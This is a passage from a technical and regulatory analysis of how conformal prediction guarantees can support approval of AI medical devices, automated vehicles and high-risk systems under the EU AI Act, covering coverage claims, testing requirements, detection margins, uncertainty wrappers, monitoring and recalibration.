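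A distribution-free guarantee could fit into this scheme, but probably not at the benchmark stage. Benchmark questions are rarely a random sample of what doctors and patients will ask, so a threshold calibrated on them carries no guarantee in the clinic. Cases from the clinical stage would suit it better. The maker would first have to define an error, such as a report that omits an urgent finding, and have qualified people check for it. Many generative devices run on another company's general-purpose model, and Katten notes that monitoring may have to cover that model too. If the supplier changes the model, the maker has to recalibrate before relying on the guarantee again.

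### The European rules

The EU Medical Device Regulation requires diagnostic devices to be accurate enough for their intended purpose, but it sets no general minimum accuracy. Manufacturers must state the limits of a device's accuracy, and a coverage figure could form part of that statement.

How closely a notified body examines the evidence depends on the device's risk class. Software that informs diagnosis is in class IIa by default. It moves to IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm a patient's health, and to III, the highest class, if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. A missed melanoma can be fatal, which is an argument for class III. For a class III device, the notified body assesses the individual device's technical documentation, whereas for IIa and most IIb devices it examines a sample from the manufacturer's range. The European Commission proposed amendments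 to the regulation in December 2025, so a reviewer should check the current text. The AI Act may add further duties.

In a clinical evaluation, the manufacturer has to use clinical data to show that the device is safe, performs as intended and benefits patients. EU guidance on medical software divides the evidence into three parts: a valid link between the software's output and the medical condition, technical performance (the software processes its inputs accurately and reliably), and clinical performance (its output is clinically useful for the intended patients).

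Coverage measured on archived photographs is evidence of technical performance. Coverage measured on new patients, in the kinds of clinic that will use the device, can also be evidence of clinical performance. Neither figure shows that patients benefit. To show that, the manufacturer would need data on what doctors do with the lists, such as how many melanomas they find earlier and how many unnecessary biopsies they order.

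Manufacturers normally follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks, which the FDA's draft also recommends. The standard defines risk as a combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. Under the standard, manufacturers decide what level of risk is acceptable, within legal limits.

A marginal coverage claim contributes very little to this calculation. Suppose 24,000 patients a year use the skin-lesion device and 2,400 of them have melanoma. A 90% claim permits an average of 2,400 misses a year, which could all be melanomas. A separate threshold for melanoma is far more useful. With 50 melanoma patients in the calibration set, the highest coverage the manufacturer can promise for melanoma is about 98%, which means the lists could omit an average of 48 melanomas a year. If doctors sent a third of those patients home, and the delay harmed a quarter of those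 sent home, four patients a year would be harmed. The guarantee supports only the figure of 48, so the manufacturer needs clinical evidence for the two fractions.

EU law also requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without making the balance of benefits and risks worse. A manufacturer that reaches a 90% target therefore still has to explain why it did not choose 95% if the higher target would add only a few harmless diagnoses to the lists. The regulation ranks safer design and protective measures above warnings. Sending every uncertain case to a specialist could count as a protective measure, but a sentence about coverage in the instructions is only information.

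**Notified body practice.** A notified body mostly reviews the manufacturer's evidence and seldom repeats the tests, but its staff could recompute the threshold from the calibration scores. Their report on their assessment of the clinical evaluation should record which guarantee they accepted and for which patients, so that the next assessor does not mistake a guarantee that holds on average over calibration sets for one that holds for a single device.

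After approval, the manufacturer must report statistically significant increases in certain incidents that are not individually serious. Its surveillance plan must state how it will detect these increases and over what period. The alarm rule from the monitoring example could be part of that method. Recalibration is more complicated than in the United States because the regulation as adopted has no direct equivalent of the FDA's change control plan. For a class III device, the manufacturer needs the notified body's approval for any change that could affect safety or performance, which may include a new threshold. The manufacturer should agree on a recalibration procedure with the notified body before it needs to recalibrate.

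### What the claim can support

An applicant may argue that a regulator has already accepted a similar guarantee. The FDA publishes summaries of most devices it authorises, and EU law requires a public summary for class III devices. We have not checked whether any of these summaries includes a conformal guarantee, so a reviewer should ask the applicant to name the device and then read its summary.

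Even a genuine precedent might prove little, because two devices can both have 90% coverage while one lists an average of 1.3 diagnoses and the other four. A 510(k) applicant who relies on coverage to show equivalence should compare both coverage and list length, preferably on the same patients.

A coverage claim is most useful for explaining how the device handles uncertainty and for giving testers and monitors a specific number to check, and least useful as evidence of clinical benefit.

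| Part of the submission | What the claim can support | What the maker must still provide |
|---|---|---|
| Software description | How the device decides which diagnoses to list | The model's design, training data and known weaknesses |
| Performance testing | A target fixed before the test | Results on new patients from other sites, with confidence intervals and subgroups |
| Risk management file | How often the list omits a named diagnosis, if the guarantee is specific to it | The severity of the harm, what doctors do next and why the remaining risk is acceptable |
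| Clinical evidence | Whether the output is correct in the intended clinics, if measured there | Evidence that doctors make better decisions with the lists |
| Monitoring and change plan | A miss rate to track and a rule for resetting the threshold | Newly diagnosed patients, an alarm rule and limits on what may change |

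## Weighing a guarantee in vehicle approval

A doctor who doubts a list of diagnoses can order a biopsy, but an automated vehicle has to act on its cameras' output many times a second. An error rate that would be excellent for the skin-lesion device can therefore be far too high for a car. Vehicle manufacturers also argue for safety differently, using a chain of claims about hazards, and a statistical guarantee can support one or two of those claims.

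### Where a missed pedestrian fits in the standards

Vehicle engineers distinguish between dangers caused by faults and dangers that arise when everything works as designed. ISO 26262 is the standard for broken parts and faulty software. The manufacturer rates each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the vehicle is in situations where they could happen, and how easily people could avoid them. The rating determines how strict development must be. At the strictest level, the usual target for dangerous random hardware failures is fewer than one per 100 million hours. That target applies to chips and wiring, not to a neural network that runs correctly but fails to detect a pedestrian.

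ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system has no fault but performs badly, such as when it overlooks a pedestrian. The manufacturer tests conditions known to cause poor performance, such as low sun or a person carrying a large box, searches for others, and sets criteria for how much risk may remain. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, also distinguishes these hazards from those caused by faults, and gives missed detections as an example of a hazard without a fault. A conformal guarantee concerns this kind of hazard.

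ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI components. Under it, the manufacturer first derives the component's requirements from the vehicle's hazards, then argues from data and tests that the component meets them. If the hazard analysis calls for detecting a crossing pedestrian at 40 metres in all but one of 10,000 encounters, a 99% guarantee allows 100 times too many misses. The order matters to a reviewer because an applicant who chooses 99% because the method can deliver it, and writes the requirement afterwards, hides this gap.

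UL 4600, an American standard first issued in 2020, covers the safety case for the whole autonomous product. It lists many topics that the case must address but sets no pass mark for safety on the road. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would show if a claim in the safety case stopped being true. A perception component's miss rate is a natural choice of indicator.

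### The UN, EU and US rules in 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two parallel texts on automated driving. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) explain in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* that UN Regulation No. 185 is for places where an authority approves vehicles before sale, such as the EU and Japan. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a second group of countries, including the United States, Canada and China.

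Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected it to take effect in about a month, but a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. The global technical regulation has no direct legal force in any country. According to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is expected to begin its own process for adopting all or part of it.

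Neither text sets a number that a reviewer could compare with a miss rate. The automated driving system (ADS) must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", and the manufacturer must show this in a safety case that draws on simulation, track tests and road tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes a typical requirement from the draft: "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". According to session minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair explained that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests.

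Sandhu and colleagues report that the UN framework assumes the software will not learn in the vehicle in ways that change its driving in real time. Gibbs and Candès's adaptive conformal method, which adjusts its threshold after every case, might conflict with that assumption if the threshold affects braking. A manufacturer should settle the question with the approval authority before building a safety case on such a method.

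A footnote in the EU's existing rules suggests 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours, as an "indicative" criterion. The manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle adds no risk compared with manual driving in similar service. The AI Act largely leaves the regulation of vehicles to these rules, which also describe specific scenarios. For example, at speeds up to 60 km/h the vehicle must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h, and this requirement includes no permitted failure rate.

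The European Commission's amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), did not change the footnote but added tests for automated valet parking, for which the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria. In one test, the assessor places the smallest road user that the system can detect in up to eight positions, including behind a curve and at the foot of a ramp. If these were eight random trials, passing them all would show only that the failure rate is below about 31%, with 95% confidence. The tests are meant to check specific abilities, so a reviewer should not read a pass as an estimate of how often the system fails.

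Because US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, no federal official has to accept a coverage claim before sale. Sidley points out that federal standards must be specific and objective, so the safety-case approach does not fit them easily, and says the US will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its rules. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases and advanced testing methods among the proposed chapters, with comments open until July 2027. For now, a federal reviewer is more likely to encounter a guarantee in a voluntary safety case or a crash investigation than in an application for approval.

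### Frames, encounters and hours

A camera running at 10 frames a second records 36,000 frames an hour. If a detector misses a visible pedestrian in 0.1% of frames, it misses the pedestrian 36 times for every hour that one is in view. A distance range with 99% coverage would exclude the true distance 360 times in that hour.

The danger from the 36 misses depends on how they are spread out. If they are independent, the vehicle fails to detect the pedestrian for five frames in a row, or half a second, about once in 28 billion hours. If instead each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another in the next frame, because the pedestrian is still in shadow or half hidden, the 36 misses form about 3.6 runs an hour, of which about 2.4 last at least five frames. The per-frame miss rate is 0.1% in both cases. In the worst case, all 36 misses are consecutive, and a car at 50 km/h travels 50 metres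 before it detects the pedestrian.

The EU rules' formula for road users who cut in front of the vehicle allows 0.1 seconds to start emergency braking, which is one frame at ten frames per second. The formula applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand, or about seven frames. It is more useful to know whether the detector recognises the road user within those seven frames than how many frames it misses, so the encounter is the natural unit of measurement.

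A low failure rate per encounter is not enough to show that a vehicle will cause few deaths per hour. If a car meets 20 pedestrians an hour who could step into its path, and its detector fails in 0.1% of encounters, it fails on average once every 50 hours. To stay within the EU's indicative criterion, no more than one in 200,000 of those failures could be fatal, even if the vehicle caused no other deaths. The manufacturer therefore needs separate evidence of how often other sensors, the pedestrian's actions or luck prevent a collision, because a coverage guarantee doesn't measure this.

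### How much driving would prove a low failure rate

By the earlier rule of thumb, a manufacturer needs about 3/p independent trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below p. For a rate of one in 1,000, the exact number is 2,995, because 0.999²⁹⁹⁵ is just under 0.05.

| Claim | Evidence needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 encounters | 2,995 independent encounters |
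| Fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| Fewer than 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour (the EU footnote) | 30 million hours |
| Fewer than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour (the limit in Levy and Perl's braking case) | 3 billion hours |

The second row comes from *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), which uses the average US death rate. It calculates that 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the distance. Fleets have grown since, and Waymo alone had passed 100 million driverless miles by late 2025, so the distance no longer looks impossible. But the average US rate includes drunk and reckless drivers, while the UN benchmark is a careful driver. If careful drivers have half the average death rate, the distance doubles to 550 million miles. The manufacturer will also have changed the software many times while covering that distance,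 and has to argue that miles driven on old versions still count.

The last row requires 3 billion hours of driving, which is not achievable before approval. A million cars, each driven an hour a day, would take about eight years to accumulate that many hours, and those cars would already be on the road.

In the early 1990s, software engineers debated whether testing could establish very low failure rates, mostly for aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that it could not do so in any practical amount of time. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. Someone who starts with no useful knowledge of a system and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only about an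 even chance of surviving another 1,000. Distribution-free methods do not remove this limit, because their evidence about rare failures also comes only from data that could contain them.

Simulation is the most common reply. A simulator can make dangerous events far more frequent than on real roads, then correct for the difference. If it makes sudden cut-ins 1,000 times as common, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated drivers to behave dangerously at critical moments and reported speeding up the evaluation by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. At the top of that range, 3 billion hours shrink to 30,000. However, the result applies to simulated roads. If the simulated fog is easier to see through than real fog, running more simulations won't reveal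 the problem, which is why the UN rules require manufacturers to show that their virtual tools are credible.

Prior evidence can also reduce the amount of testing, but its effect depends on how high the failure rate would be if the assessor is wrong. Suppose an assessor who has reviewed the design is 90% sure the failure rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour. If the alternative is 10⁻⁶, a million hours without a failure reduce the remaining doubt from 10% to about 4%. If the alternative is 10⁻⁸, the same million hours reduce it only to 9.9%. Almost all the confidence in the second case comes from the design review, and the safety case should make that clear.

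Redundancy looks like the strongest reply in theory, but its benefit depends on how often the sensors fail together. If a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in 10,000, and their misses are independent, both miss the same one only once in 100 million encounters. But if just 1% of the camera's misses happen in conditions that also make the radar miss, the joint rate is at least one in a million. Butler and Finelli objected that a manufacturer cannot demonstrate independence without roughly the amount of testing it hoped to avoid. There was good reason to doubt independence, since in a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of one program failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Different kinds of sensor probably share fewer weaknesses than programs written to one specification, so redundancy is still worth having, but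 a manufacturer that multiplies the sensors' miss rates needs separate evidence for the result.

Manufacturers can also count near misses, which are much more common than crashes. A European Commission paper from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, reports tests of near-miss indicators on recorded drives containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving fairly well, with a score of 0.883 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the recordings came from human drivers, and an automated vehicle may crash in situations that people handle easily.

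### Conformal prediction for object detection

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds, and the simplest conformal method enlarges these boxes. For each pedestrian in the calibration images, the manufacturer measures how far the true outline extends beyond each side of the predicted box and takes the largest of the four distances as the score. The usual rule turns these scores into a threshold in pixels, and the system adds that margin to every side of every new box. With a 90% target, an enlarged box contains the whole pedestrian nine times out of ten, on average.

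A margin in pixels covers a greater width at longer distances, which can cause unnecessary braking. Suppose the margin is 10 pixels on each side and the camera's focal length is equivalent to 1,000 pixels. At 50 metres, a pedestrian half a metre wide fills 10 pixels, and the enlarged box corresponds to a width of 1.5 metres. At 100 metres, the box corresponds to 2.5 metres. Someone standing on the pavement a metre from the kerb may then appear to reach the road, and a vehicle programmed to be cautious will brake. A reviewer should therefore ask for box sizes in metres at several distances, and for the number of unnecessary braking events they cause.

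The guarantee also depends on what counts as one error. Using images of railway signals from a train driver's viewpoint, Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) compared calibrating for each box, calibrating for each image, and conformal risk control with a loss such as the share of a signal left outside its box, in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*. If an image contains five objects and the system covers each with 90% probability, independently of the others, at least one falls outside its box in 41% of such images. A guarantee for the whole image prevents such a high rate but needs larger margins. Andéol and colleagues also compared detectors by how much their boxes had to grow, which is a sensible test because calibration can bring even a poor detector up to the target coverage.

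Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2024) tested a two-step method on street scenes and everyday photographs in *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction*. The first step produces a set of possible labels for an object, such as "pedestrian" and "cyclist". The second uses the largest margin that any of those labels requires, so the guarantee for the box can still hold if the first guess at the label is wrong. The boxes met the intended coverage without becoming impractically wide.

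But the guarantee covers only objects that the detector has found. Enlarging the boxes does not help when the detector misses a pedestrian entirely, which is the most important failure for braking. A detector that finds 95% of pedestrians and covers 90% of those leaves 14.5% of all pedestrians either undetected or partly outside their boxes. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that first sets how confident the detector must be to report an object, to limit the share of objects missed, and then sets the margins. This is closer to what a regulator needs, but the guarantee is still an average over images, and it requires exchangeability, which successive frames from a single drive lack.

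### Uncertainty wrappers

Engineers at Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering developed an alternative with safety cases in mind, called an uncertainty wrapper (Kläs and Sembach, 2019, *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*). The wrapper is separate software around the model. It leaves the model's answer unchanged and attaches an upper limit on the chance that the answer is wrong.

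The wrapper uses a decision tree to sort cases into groups with different error rates, based on conditions that affect input quality, such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens. The manufacturer then computes an exact binomial bound on each group's error rate from separate calibration data. Suppose a traffic-sign reader makes two errors on 400 images taken in clear daylight and eight on 100 images taken in rain at night. With 95% confidence, its error rate is at most 1.6% in the first group and 14% in the second. The vehicle can then rely on the sign reader in clear daylight and fall back on map data on rainy nights.

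A second part of the wrapper estimates the chance that the vehicle is outside the conditions the manufacturer designed the model for. If that chance is 5% on a clear day, the combined uncertainty is 1 − 0.984 × 0.95, or about 6.5%. The two parts deserve different weight. The first has a statistical guarantee if the calibration images are independent and representative. The second depends on how the manufacturer measures similarity to familiar conditions, and nobody has a sample that represents all unfamiliar conditions.

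The confidence level also applies to each group's bound separately, so a manufacturer has to correct for the number of groups to be 95% sure that all the bounds hold, just as *Learn then Test* corrects for the number of settings. An assessor who wants a limit of 0.1% in every group needs at least 2,995 independent, error-free cases from each group.

Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches in *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper*. Wrappers gave the more reliable estimates of whether a single answer was wrong, a task for which conformal prediction was not designed. For prediction sets, a combination of the two adapted best to easy and hard cases and came closest to the intended coverage across different conditions. The choice should depend on how the vehicle uses the output. A braking system can use a range of distances by assuming that the pedestrian is at the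 near end. A speed controller needs a single speed limit and an estimate of how reliable it is, so a wrapper suits it better.

### From the component to the vehicle

A guarantee is most useful in vehicle approval when it addresses a requirement for one perception component and specifies the operating conditions and the unit of error. An acceptable claim might be: "In daylight and dry weather, on the listed roads, we are 95% confident that the detector fails to find a crossing pedestrian by 40 metres in at most one in 1,000 encounters." An assessor can check this with 2,995 new encounters from separate drives, provided the detector succeeds in all of them.

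A distribution-free method can also help monitor the system at run time. When the range of distances becomes too wide, or a wrapper's limit too high, the vehicle can slow down or stop in a safe place. But a monitor that checks the system 10 times a second and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of checks does so 36 times an hour, and a car that brakes for no reason that often endangers the traffic behind it. The manufacturer should test the monitor and the vehicle's response together.

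The guarantee does not extend to the vehicle, partly because miss rates add up. If five components each meet a 99% guarantee for the same encounter, they are only guaranteed to all work in at least 95% of encounters. A vehicle can also detect everyone correctly and still crash because it misjudged a gap. The way it drives also affects what its cameras see. If a new planning program makes the vehicle approach junctions faster, the cameras will see pedestrians at distances and angles that were rare in the calibration data, even if the detector is unchanged.

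In some vehicles, one AI model handles everything from the camera image to the driving decision, so there is no separate perception component to certify. Japan raised this type of design at a UN working group in October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's paper lists concerns about how little an investigator can see of the model's decisions and proposes considering specific requirements for such systems. A manufacturer could still calibrate the planned path or the predicted distance to other road users, but an assessor could not trace a missed pedestrian to a detector with its own requirement and test results.

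Approving the driving system separately from the car would not remove the difficulty either. A UK paper for the same meeting considered this option to spare suppliers from repeating the whole assessment for every model of car. It warned that the requirements are hard to split and that legal responsibility could become unclear, and it proposed that validation still be done in the vehicle. The same caution applies to a calibrated detector. If a manufacturer mounts the camera half a metre higher on a van than on the car used to collect the calibration data, the assessor should ask for new encounters recorded from the van.

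## Weighing a guarantee under the EU AI Act

The AI Act covers systems as different as the skin-lesion device and a program that ranks job applicants, so it states its technical requirements in general terms and sets no maximum error rate for any of them. According to *Article 15* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a high-risk system must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy". The provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, proposes what is appropriate. Levy and Perl would like a public authority to set a number, but none has. A reviewer therefore cannot compare 90% coverage with a figure in the law, and has to compare it with each duty that the provider says the guarantee helps to meet.

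### Which systems the Act covers, and from when

A system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants, scoring credit, marking exams and identifying people remotely by their faces. Annex I lists EU product laws. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs a third-party assessment. The skin-lesion device is high-risk in the second way.

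The duties for listed uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the standards and national authorities that providers needed were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) therefore postponed them. Parliament and the Council adopted it on 8 July 2026, the Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July. As of December 2026, the main dates ahead are:

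| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on fitting the Act's duties into existing product procedures |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which duties it will limit where product law protects people equally well |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidance on monitoring plans, with a template |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for the uses listed in Annex III |
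| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies that assess AI under product laws to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in products covered by Annex I |

An applicant who writes today that a coverage guarantee "meets Article 15" is describing preparation for a duty that does not yet apply.

A provider that lawfully sells the first unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. A maker that launches the skin-lesion device in June 2028 could rely on this exemption for years, although the medical device rules would still apply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

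Whether the Act's requirements apply directly to a product depends on which section of Annex I lists the law governing it. They apply directly under Section A, which still lists the medical device rules because the amendment moved only machinery out. From August 2028, the maker of the skin-lesion device will therefore have to satisfy both the Act and the medical device rules. This could change because the Commission may limit some of the Act's duties for medical devices through the measures due by 2 August 2027, and its December 2025 proposal to reform the medical device rules would move them to Section B.

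Vehicles are already in Section B, where almost none of the Act's high-risk articles apply directly. The EU intends to write equivalent requirements into the vehicle rules over time. A car manufacturer that offers a coverage figure as proof of compliance with Article 15 is citing the wrong law, and the approval authority should judge the figure under the vehicle rules described in the previous section.

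### Who checks the claim

For most uses in Annex III, the provider assesses its own system and signs a declaration of conformity. Nobody outside the provider has to see the coverage calculation before the system goes on sale. A national market surveillance authority can ask for the documentation afterwards, so the first outsider to check a recruitment tool's guarantee may be an official investigating a complaint years later. That official can recompute the threshold only if the provider kept the calibration scores.

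Biometric systems are the exception, because their providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission can adopt when standards are missing. Otherwise they need a notified body. The standards for accuracy do not exist yet, so a provider that had to choose an assessment route now would need a notified body.

For products under Section A, the provider follows the procedure in the product law, and the assessor adds the AI Act's requirements. The notified body that examines the skin-lesion device as a medical device will therefore also check whether its accuracy is appropriate under the AI Act. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid a notified body by applying harmonised standards. The amended Article 43 keeps this option for products with high-risk AI, but only if the manufacturer also applies standards or common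 specifications that cover all of the Act's technical requirements.

The amendment also introduces codes that show what each notified body may assess. The skin-lesion device falls under the code for medical devices and the code for systems that process images and video. Because the codes describe products and technologies, they don't show whether anyone at the body can tell a marginal guarantee from a calibration-conditional one. A body without this expertise should hire a statistician before it accepts a coverage claim.

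### Risk management

Article 9 requires providers to test a high-risk system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. A conformal claim fits this wording because coverage is a metric and 90% is a probabilistic threshold. If the provider recorded its target before testing and a test on new patients supports the claim, the file shows that the provider met this part of the testing requirement. The words "prior defined" also give a reviewer a legal basis for asking when the provider chose 90% and what else it tried.

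The harder part of the duty is showing that the threshold suits the purpose. The provider has to identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. An overall coverage figure does not correspond to any one of these risks, so the file also needs a limit for each serious mistake, such as omitting melanoma, and the provider's reasons for choosing it.

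Many of the listed uses have no true answer for a prediction set to contain. Suppose a recruitment tool sorts applicants into "interview", "reserve" and "reject", and the provider calibrated it on recruiters' past decisions. A 90% guarantee means that, for nine applicants in ten, the prediction set contains the decision those recruiters would have made. If the recruiters discriminated against older applicants, the tool could do the same and still have high coverage. The guarantee is evidence that the tool agrees with past decisions, and the provider needs separate evidence that those decisions were fair.

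### Representative data

Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, with suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. A coverage guarantee assumes that the data are representative, so it cannot prove that they are. The evidence has to come from how the provider recruited the patients and how those patients compare with the people on whom the device will be used.

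The Act does not mention calibration sets. It defines validation data as data for evaluating a trained system and tuning the settings that training does not learn. The conformal threshold is one such setting, so the data from the 500 patients are most naturally validation data. The Act defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation, so the maker needs other patients for testing, as it would under the FDA's draft guidance.

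A calibration set can also serve the aims of Article 10 and still break the conditions of the theorem. Suppose one patient in ten has dark skin, and the maker recruits 250 such patients among its 500 so that it can study them properly. With a shared threshold, the device misses 16% of them and 4% of the others, which makes 10% of the calibration set. In ordinary use, the miss rate is 0.1 × 16% + 0.9 × 4% = 5.2%. The overall miss rate is then well below the claimed 10%, and the lists are longer than necessary for most patients, but patients with dark skin still have a miss rate of 16%. If the maker had over-recruited the easier group instead, the device would miss more than 10% in use. Separate thresholds for the two groups would solve both problems, so a reviewer should welcome deliberate over-recruitment but ask how the maker allowed for it.

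Checking coverage by group may require sensitive information such as ethnic origin. A new Article 4a lets providers process such data to detect and correct bias, but only when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The provider must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The evidence for a subgroup claim may therefore be gone before a second reviewer can check it, so the provider should keep the counts of patients and misses in each group. A reviewer needs only these counts to recompute an exact binomial bound.

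### Accuracy and robustness

Article 15 requires providers to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use. It does not prescribe the metrics, so a provider may declare coverage. But a coverage figure cannot show an appropriate level of accuracy unless the provider also gives the length of the lists.

Recital 74, one of the explanatory statements that precede the Act's articles, ties accuracy to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. This gives the reviewer a legal basis for comparing the device's list lengths with those of competing devices at the same coverage. *Article 15*, a guide to checking compliance from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes the suitability of accuracy thresholds among the points that need an assessment in context rather than a yes-or-no answer.

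The system must also perform consistently throughout its life, a duty that a coverage claim can support only in combination with monitoring.

The claim contributes very little to the case for robustness. Providers must make the system as resilient as possible to faults and inconsistencies, and resilient to attacks, including inputs designed to make the model fail. A conformal guarantee assumes that nobody is choosing inputs for that purpose. The file needs test results on photographs taken in bad light and with different phones, and results from deliberate attempts to fool the model.

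Article 15 also requires providers of systems that continue to learn after sale to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Recalibrating a conformal method can create such a feedback loop. Suppose the device omits melanoma from a patient's list, the doctor trusts the list and records a mole, and the maker later uses that record as the true diagnosis. The miss then counts as a success in the next calibration, so the device's coverage appears better than it is. The maker can break the loop by using diagnoses from doctors who have not seen the lists.

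### Documentation and instructions

Article 11 and Annex IV require the provider's technical documentation to, among other things, describe its validation and testing procedures and data, include dated and signed test reports, and give the expected accuracy both overall and for specific groups of people. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the current wording. The conformal theorem helps with one part of the documentation, the explanation of how the system arrives at its lists and why they should have the stated coverage, but it doesn't supply any of the test results.

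Annex IV also requires the provider to explain why its performance metrics are appropriate for the system. This may be the most useful requirement for a reviewer, because the maker of the skin-lesion device must justify choosing overall coverage rather than, for example, the share of melanomas missed. If the maker's only justification is that the method guarantees coverage, it has chosen the metric to suit the method.

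Smaller companies may give the Annex IV information in a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. The documentation must still demonstrate compliance, so a reviewer can insist on basic facts such as the number of independent patients a reported percentage is based on.

Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of accuracy that the provider tested and that users can expect, any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it, and, when appropriate, performance for specific groups. "90% coverage" addresses only the first. The maker would also have to state, for instance, that it has no test results from cancer clinics and that coverage there may be lower because melanoma is more common.

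### Monitoring after sale

Article 72 requires providers to actively collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime, following a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The original guarantee does not replace this data, but its coverage claim gives providers a number to track. They could use an alarm rule like the one described earlier for the skin-lesion device to detect a decline.

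The Commission originally had to impose a template for these plans. The amendment replaced this with guidance and an optional template, to give providers more room to design their own systems. Until the guidance appears, a reviewer has to judge each plan on its merits. A plan to "monitor coverage" is inadequate unless it also explains where the correct answers will come from.

For some listed uses, the true outcomes may never be known. A company that rejects an applicant does not learn whether they would have been good at the job. If the provider of a recruitment tool monitors only the people its customers hired, the tool could be wrong about most rejected applicants without affecting the measured coverage. Interviewing a random sample of the applicants the tool would reject would supply some of the missing information, but the provider can do this only if its customers agree.

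The Act also requires those customers, when they use a high-risk system, to ensure that the input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A clinic that buys different cameras therefore shares responsibility for whether its photographs match the calibration set. The maker should tell clinics which changes matter and ask them to report those changes.

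### Recalibration as a change planned in advance

Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", but paragraph 4 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

Ordinary recalibration does not fit this exception neatly. Recital 128 describes continued learning as a system automatically adapting how it carries out its functions, whereas the maker of the skin-lesion device would collect 200 new diagnoses, compute a new threshold and send out an update. The Act's general definition of a substantial modification is more helpful because it covers only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that affect compliance or alter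 the intended purpose. A recalibration procedure that the maker set out from the start should therefore not require a new assessment.

The four rules suggested earlier for an FDA change control plan would be much better than a statement such as "we will recalibrate when necessary," which is not a plan. Their limit on list length matters here too. If the lists averaged 1.8 diagnoses at the initial assessment and recalibration raises the average to 3.5, the reviewer should expect a new assessment.

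Gibbs and Candès's adaptive method, which moves its threshold after every case, is closer to what the exception describes. The provider can specify the updating rule exactly, but this determines only the long-run average miss rate. A reviewer might ask the provider to keep the working miscoverage level within a fixed range, for example 5% to 15%. That would make the system more predictable but remove the guarantee, because the proof requires the system to be able to list every possible answer after enough misses. For a high-risk system, a firm limit on change usually matters more than the mathematical guarantee.

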